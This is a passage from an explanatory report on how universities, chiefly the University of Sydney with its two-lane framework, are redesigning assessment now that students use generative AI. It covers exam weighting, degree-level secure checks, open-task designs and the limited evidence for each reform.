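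Average grades rose by 5.9% between October 2022 and October 2023, and pass rates by 33.3%. The researchers suggest that AI helped students express themselves in English. That may well be part of the reason, but you'd expect the same rise if chatbots were writing more of the work. The researchers acknowledge that the pilot had no comparison group, so it only weakly supports the later claim by Perkins and colleagues that studies have shown the scale to be effective at improving outcomes and reducing misconduct.

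### Sydney's two lanes

The University of Sydney has abandoned intermediate levels of permitted AI use and now puts every task into one of two lanes, which *The Sydney Assessment Framework* sets out in detail. The university's *Frequently asked questions about the two-lane approach to assessment* rejects scales and traffic-light systems for unsupervised work because any rule that staff can't enforce damages validity.

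| | Lane 1: secure | Lane 2: open |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Checking what students have learned | Helping students learn |
| Examples | Final exams, tests during the semester, supervised class tasks, placements | Quizzes, data analysis, essays, presentations, debates, theses |
| Supervision | In person | Not secured |
| Who decides about AI | The examiner, who can usually ban, limit or allow it | Nobody may ban or limit it |
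| Where staff plan it | Mainly across the degree | Mainly within each course |

The University of Sydney (2024) announced that from the first semester of 2025 students could use AI outside exams and tests unless their teacher forbade it. In the second semester the two lanes replaced that arrangement, and teachers could no longer forbid AI in open work. Students must still disclose their AI use, according to Universitas 21 (2025), a network of universities, though this relies on their honesty.

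The central exams office runs final exams, while course coordinators are responsible for tests during the semester and supervised class tasks. An educational designer proposes a category for each existing task, and the course coordinator confirms it. Universitas 21 puts the number of tasks to reclassify at about 25,000.

Moving an essay into the open lane doesn't improve the essay question. Corbin and colleagues, one of whom helped design Sydney's system, argue in a passage that Carrigan quotes that calling a task "open" without redesigning it keeps the illusion going. Even an honours thesis counts as open, so its mark may show little about the student unless the department also questions them in person.

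### When a Sydney exam allows AI

Teachers at the University of Sydney can allow AI in a supervised exam, but they have to change the default setting, which is no AI, according to *AI Use Policy in USyd Academic Integrity from 2025* (Zhang, 2025), a notice to the university's mathematicians. Whether or not AI is allowed, a written final must count for 30% to 60% of the course, and an oral or practical final for 10% to 60%. Someone must also supervise in person and be able to restrict devices, including smart glasses, rings and earpieces.

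The University of Sydney gives architecture as an example. Architects already use image generators to develop ideas, so a student might use one in a mock meeting with a client while an examiner watches. The examiner would see whether the student can turn the client's objections into a better design, which a finished picture wouldn't show.

The framework leaves the details to the examiner, including which chatbot students may use. That choice can make a difference of many marks, as it did in the bioprocess engineering exams. The final at Corvinus, where AI was allowed, shows that marks may still be a poor measure of what students know.

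Schools in New South Wales, the state that includes Sydney, are taking a different approach from the university. The NSW Department of Education's *New rules for schools on AI in take-home HSC assessments* (2026) limits schools to one take-home task for the Higher School Certificate, the state's final school qualification, and that task can count for at most 15% of the school-based assessment. This restricts how much a chatbot can affect the result without trying to control what students do at home.

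### How much should the open work count?

Under the two-lane approach, a pass is trustworthy only if students can't pass on open work alone. Suppose a course has a pass mark of 50%, a supervised exam worth 30% and open tasks worth 70%. A student who scores 85% on the open tasks with a chatbot's help gets 59.5 marks out of 100 and passes even with zero in the exam. If the exam counts for 60% instead, the same student needs about 27% in it to pass.

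The simplest solution is to make the exam a hurdle that students must pass to pass the course. The University of Sydney reports that some disciplines are considering this, with open work marked only as pass or fail. But it also suggests giving open tasks more weight because students spend more effort on them. With a hurdle, the extra weight would be safe for deciding who passes but less safe for deciding who gets a distinction, since the open tasks would still produce most of the difference between a 65 and an 85.

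### Checking a whole degree instead of every course

Australian law requires universities to show that graduates have met the stated learning outcomes. The regulator, TEQSA, commissioned non-binding guidance from Lodge and colleagues, which describes three ways to do this now that nobody can reliably detect AI use. A university can put at least one secure task in every course, plan a few secure tasks across the degree, or combine the two.

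Securing every course is quicker, because teachers can do it without reorganising the degree. But it takes a lot of supervision, and every coordinator has to know how to secure a task. Lodge and colleagues prefer planning across the degree, which they expect to need fewer secure tasks and less work in the long run. They warn that this planning takes a lot of resources to set up and that teachers may resent losing control of their own courses. They also worry that universities using any of these approaches will fall back on timed exams because they are familiar.

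A three-year biology degree with eight courses a year might work like this:

| When | Secure check | AI |
|---|---|---|
| End of year 1 | Written exam on cells, genetics and basic statistics | Not allowed |
| End of year 2 | Laboratory practical, then analysis of an unfamiliar dataset with questions from an examiner | One chatbot, on university computers, for the analysis only |
| End of year 3 | Questions in person about a research project, plus a short supervised task based on it | Any AI for the project, none during the check |

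Students may use AI for everything else in the 24 courses. A first-year student can have a chatbot write every lab report but must interpret a genetic cross without one in June. The University of Sydney says, crudely, that students who bypass the learning will fail the assessments of that learning.

The saving in staff time could be large. On the previous section's assumptions for 300 students, a three-hour exam in each of the 24 courses would take about 2,800 staff hours. Three checks, each made up of a three-hour exam and a 15-minute oral with two examiners, would take about 800. (Both figures leave out the marking of open work.)

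With only three checks, each one matters more. Suppose a well-prepared student has a 95% chance of passing each check, a poorly prepared student has a 35% chance, and the results are independent. About 14% of the well-prepared students would fail at least one check, while 4% of the poorly prepared ones would pass all three. Allowing one resit per check would cut the first figure to below 1% but raise the second to 19%. A department would have to decide whether it is worse to fail well-prepared students or to pass poorly prepared ones, and the answer is probably different for nursing and history.

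The student who outsourced those lab reports also finds out late, after eight courses instead of one. A practice check halfway through the year would help. The checks are harder to schedule for students who switch degrees or combine biology with history, because they may miss a check or face two sets. Lodge and colleagues say there are few successful examples in such flexible degrees. Professional degrees such as medicine suit the approach better, because their students take much the same courses.

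### What do students do in an open task?

In an open task, the examiner assumes that students have a chatbot and tries to mark something other than its output. The examples below combine published advice with invented details.

**Criticising AI output.** Public health students get a clinical trial article and a chatbot's summary of it. They find the mistakes in the summary, point to the evidence and say which mistake could harm a patient. The marker gives credit for the importance of the errors they find and the quality of their reasons. Northeastern University's *Assessment in an AI-Ubiquitous World* recommends having students judge work produced without AI, with AI's help and by AI itself. The weakness is that a student can give both documents to a second chatbot and ask it to find the mistakes. To check that students can do this themselves, the teacher could hand out a new half-page summary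 in class and watch them correct it.

In staged work, a student hands in a proposal, a list of evidence, a draft and a final essay over several weeks. *Considerations for Effective Online Assessment in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests also marking a commentary in which students say which feedback they accepted or rejected and why. A chatbot can write the whole series, including a weak first draft and a thoughtful account of how it improved. Because students can fabricate such records, the paper recommends comparing them with a live explanation or practical performance.

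The University of Sydney's framework lets a department split a task into an open presentation followed by secure questions. In the Business School orals, examiners use both the prepared talk and the answers to mark how well students know the assigned readings. The questions have to be asked in person because the university's *TL;DR* lists online oral exams, and videos with the student's own face and voice, among the formats that AI threatens.

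Computer science students build a booking system with AI coding tools and keep a log of their decisions. Duke Kunshan University suggests asking students what they delegated to AI, what errors they found and where they overruled it. Examiners mark the design and the reasons for each decision, such as why the system locks a seat before payment. A chatbot could invent a convincing log from the finished code in a minute, but it would be harder to fake a supervised session in which the examiner changes one requirement and the student has to alter the program.

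Duke Kunshan University also suggests basing assessments on students' own experience or local circumstances, which it considers harder to automate. This probably helps less than it sounds, because, as *Considerations for Effective Online Assessment in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* points out, AI can write a personal reflection or a realistic case report if the student supplies enough context.

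### Which of these reforms has anyone tested?

| Reform | Published evidence | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AI Assessment Scale in Vietnam | Misconduct cases, grades and pass rates before and after | A comparison group and a measure of learning |
| Business School orals at Sydney | Teachers' reports of marking time, appeals and student opinion | A comparison group and the consistency of marks |
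| Sydney's two lanes | Rules, dates and numbers of tasks | Effects on cheating, learning or workload |
| Checks across a whole degree | Expert guidance for Australian universities | Any outcome data |
| Open tasks described above | Recommendations and examples | Any trial |

In a survey reported by *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 73.2% of students said assessment had adapted to AI, but only 46.3% thought it was appropriate now that AI use is widespread. Students' opinions can't show whether the marks are valid. The study recommends that universities test how effective methods such as oral explanations are and how much work they create.

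Some evidence suggests that a later check changes how students use AI. Dickinson and Marshall (2026), in *An accountability moment is what makes AI work for learning*, describe two students in the same British focus group. A mathematics student who used AI on assignments still worked through them, knowing that an exam on similar material was coming. A computing student whose course had no exam let AI structure a whole assignment on "autopilot". In the accompanying survey of 1,055 students, 38% said they sometimes submitted work they couldn't fully explain without going back to their sources.

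Two students are only an illustration, and mathematics and computing differ in other ways. Even monthly exams didn't stop most of the established AI users in the Chinese schools from outsourcing their homework, so a check at the end of the year may be too far off to change how students work months earlier.

The claims about workload are just as uncertain. Lodge and colleagues expect that having fewer secure tasks will eventually save time, but they give no figures for how much work the change itself would take. Ransome argues that reform driven by compliance adds to staff workloads without improving learning, but also offers no data. Staged tasks are likely to take longer to mark than a single essay unless teachers skim the drafts, which would make the drafts less useful as evidence.

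### Paid and free chatbots

Open tasks may reward students who can afford a better chatbot. Perkins and colleagues suggest that universities provide the tools or design tasks that students can do well with free ones, though they admit neither solution is perfect. Some universities are now buying access for everyone. In September 2026, iTnews' *University of Sydney to roll out ChatGPT Edu to students* reported that Sydney would give students OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for universities. iTnews' *UNSW reveals new measures to deal with AI cheating* reported that UNSW was expanding access to 80,000 students, staff and researchers.

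A university-wide chatbot licence gives poorer students a decent tool, but it can't put all students on equal terms in open tasks. The University of Sydney doesn't let teachers restrict AI in open work, so a student can still pay for a stronger chatbot than the one it provides. Examiners can make everyone use the same chatbot only in a supervised exam.
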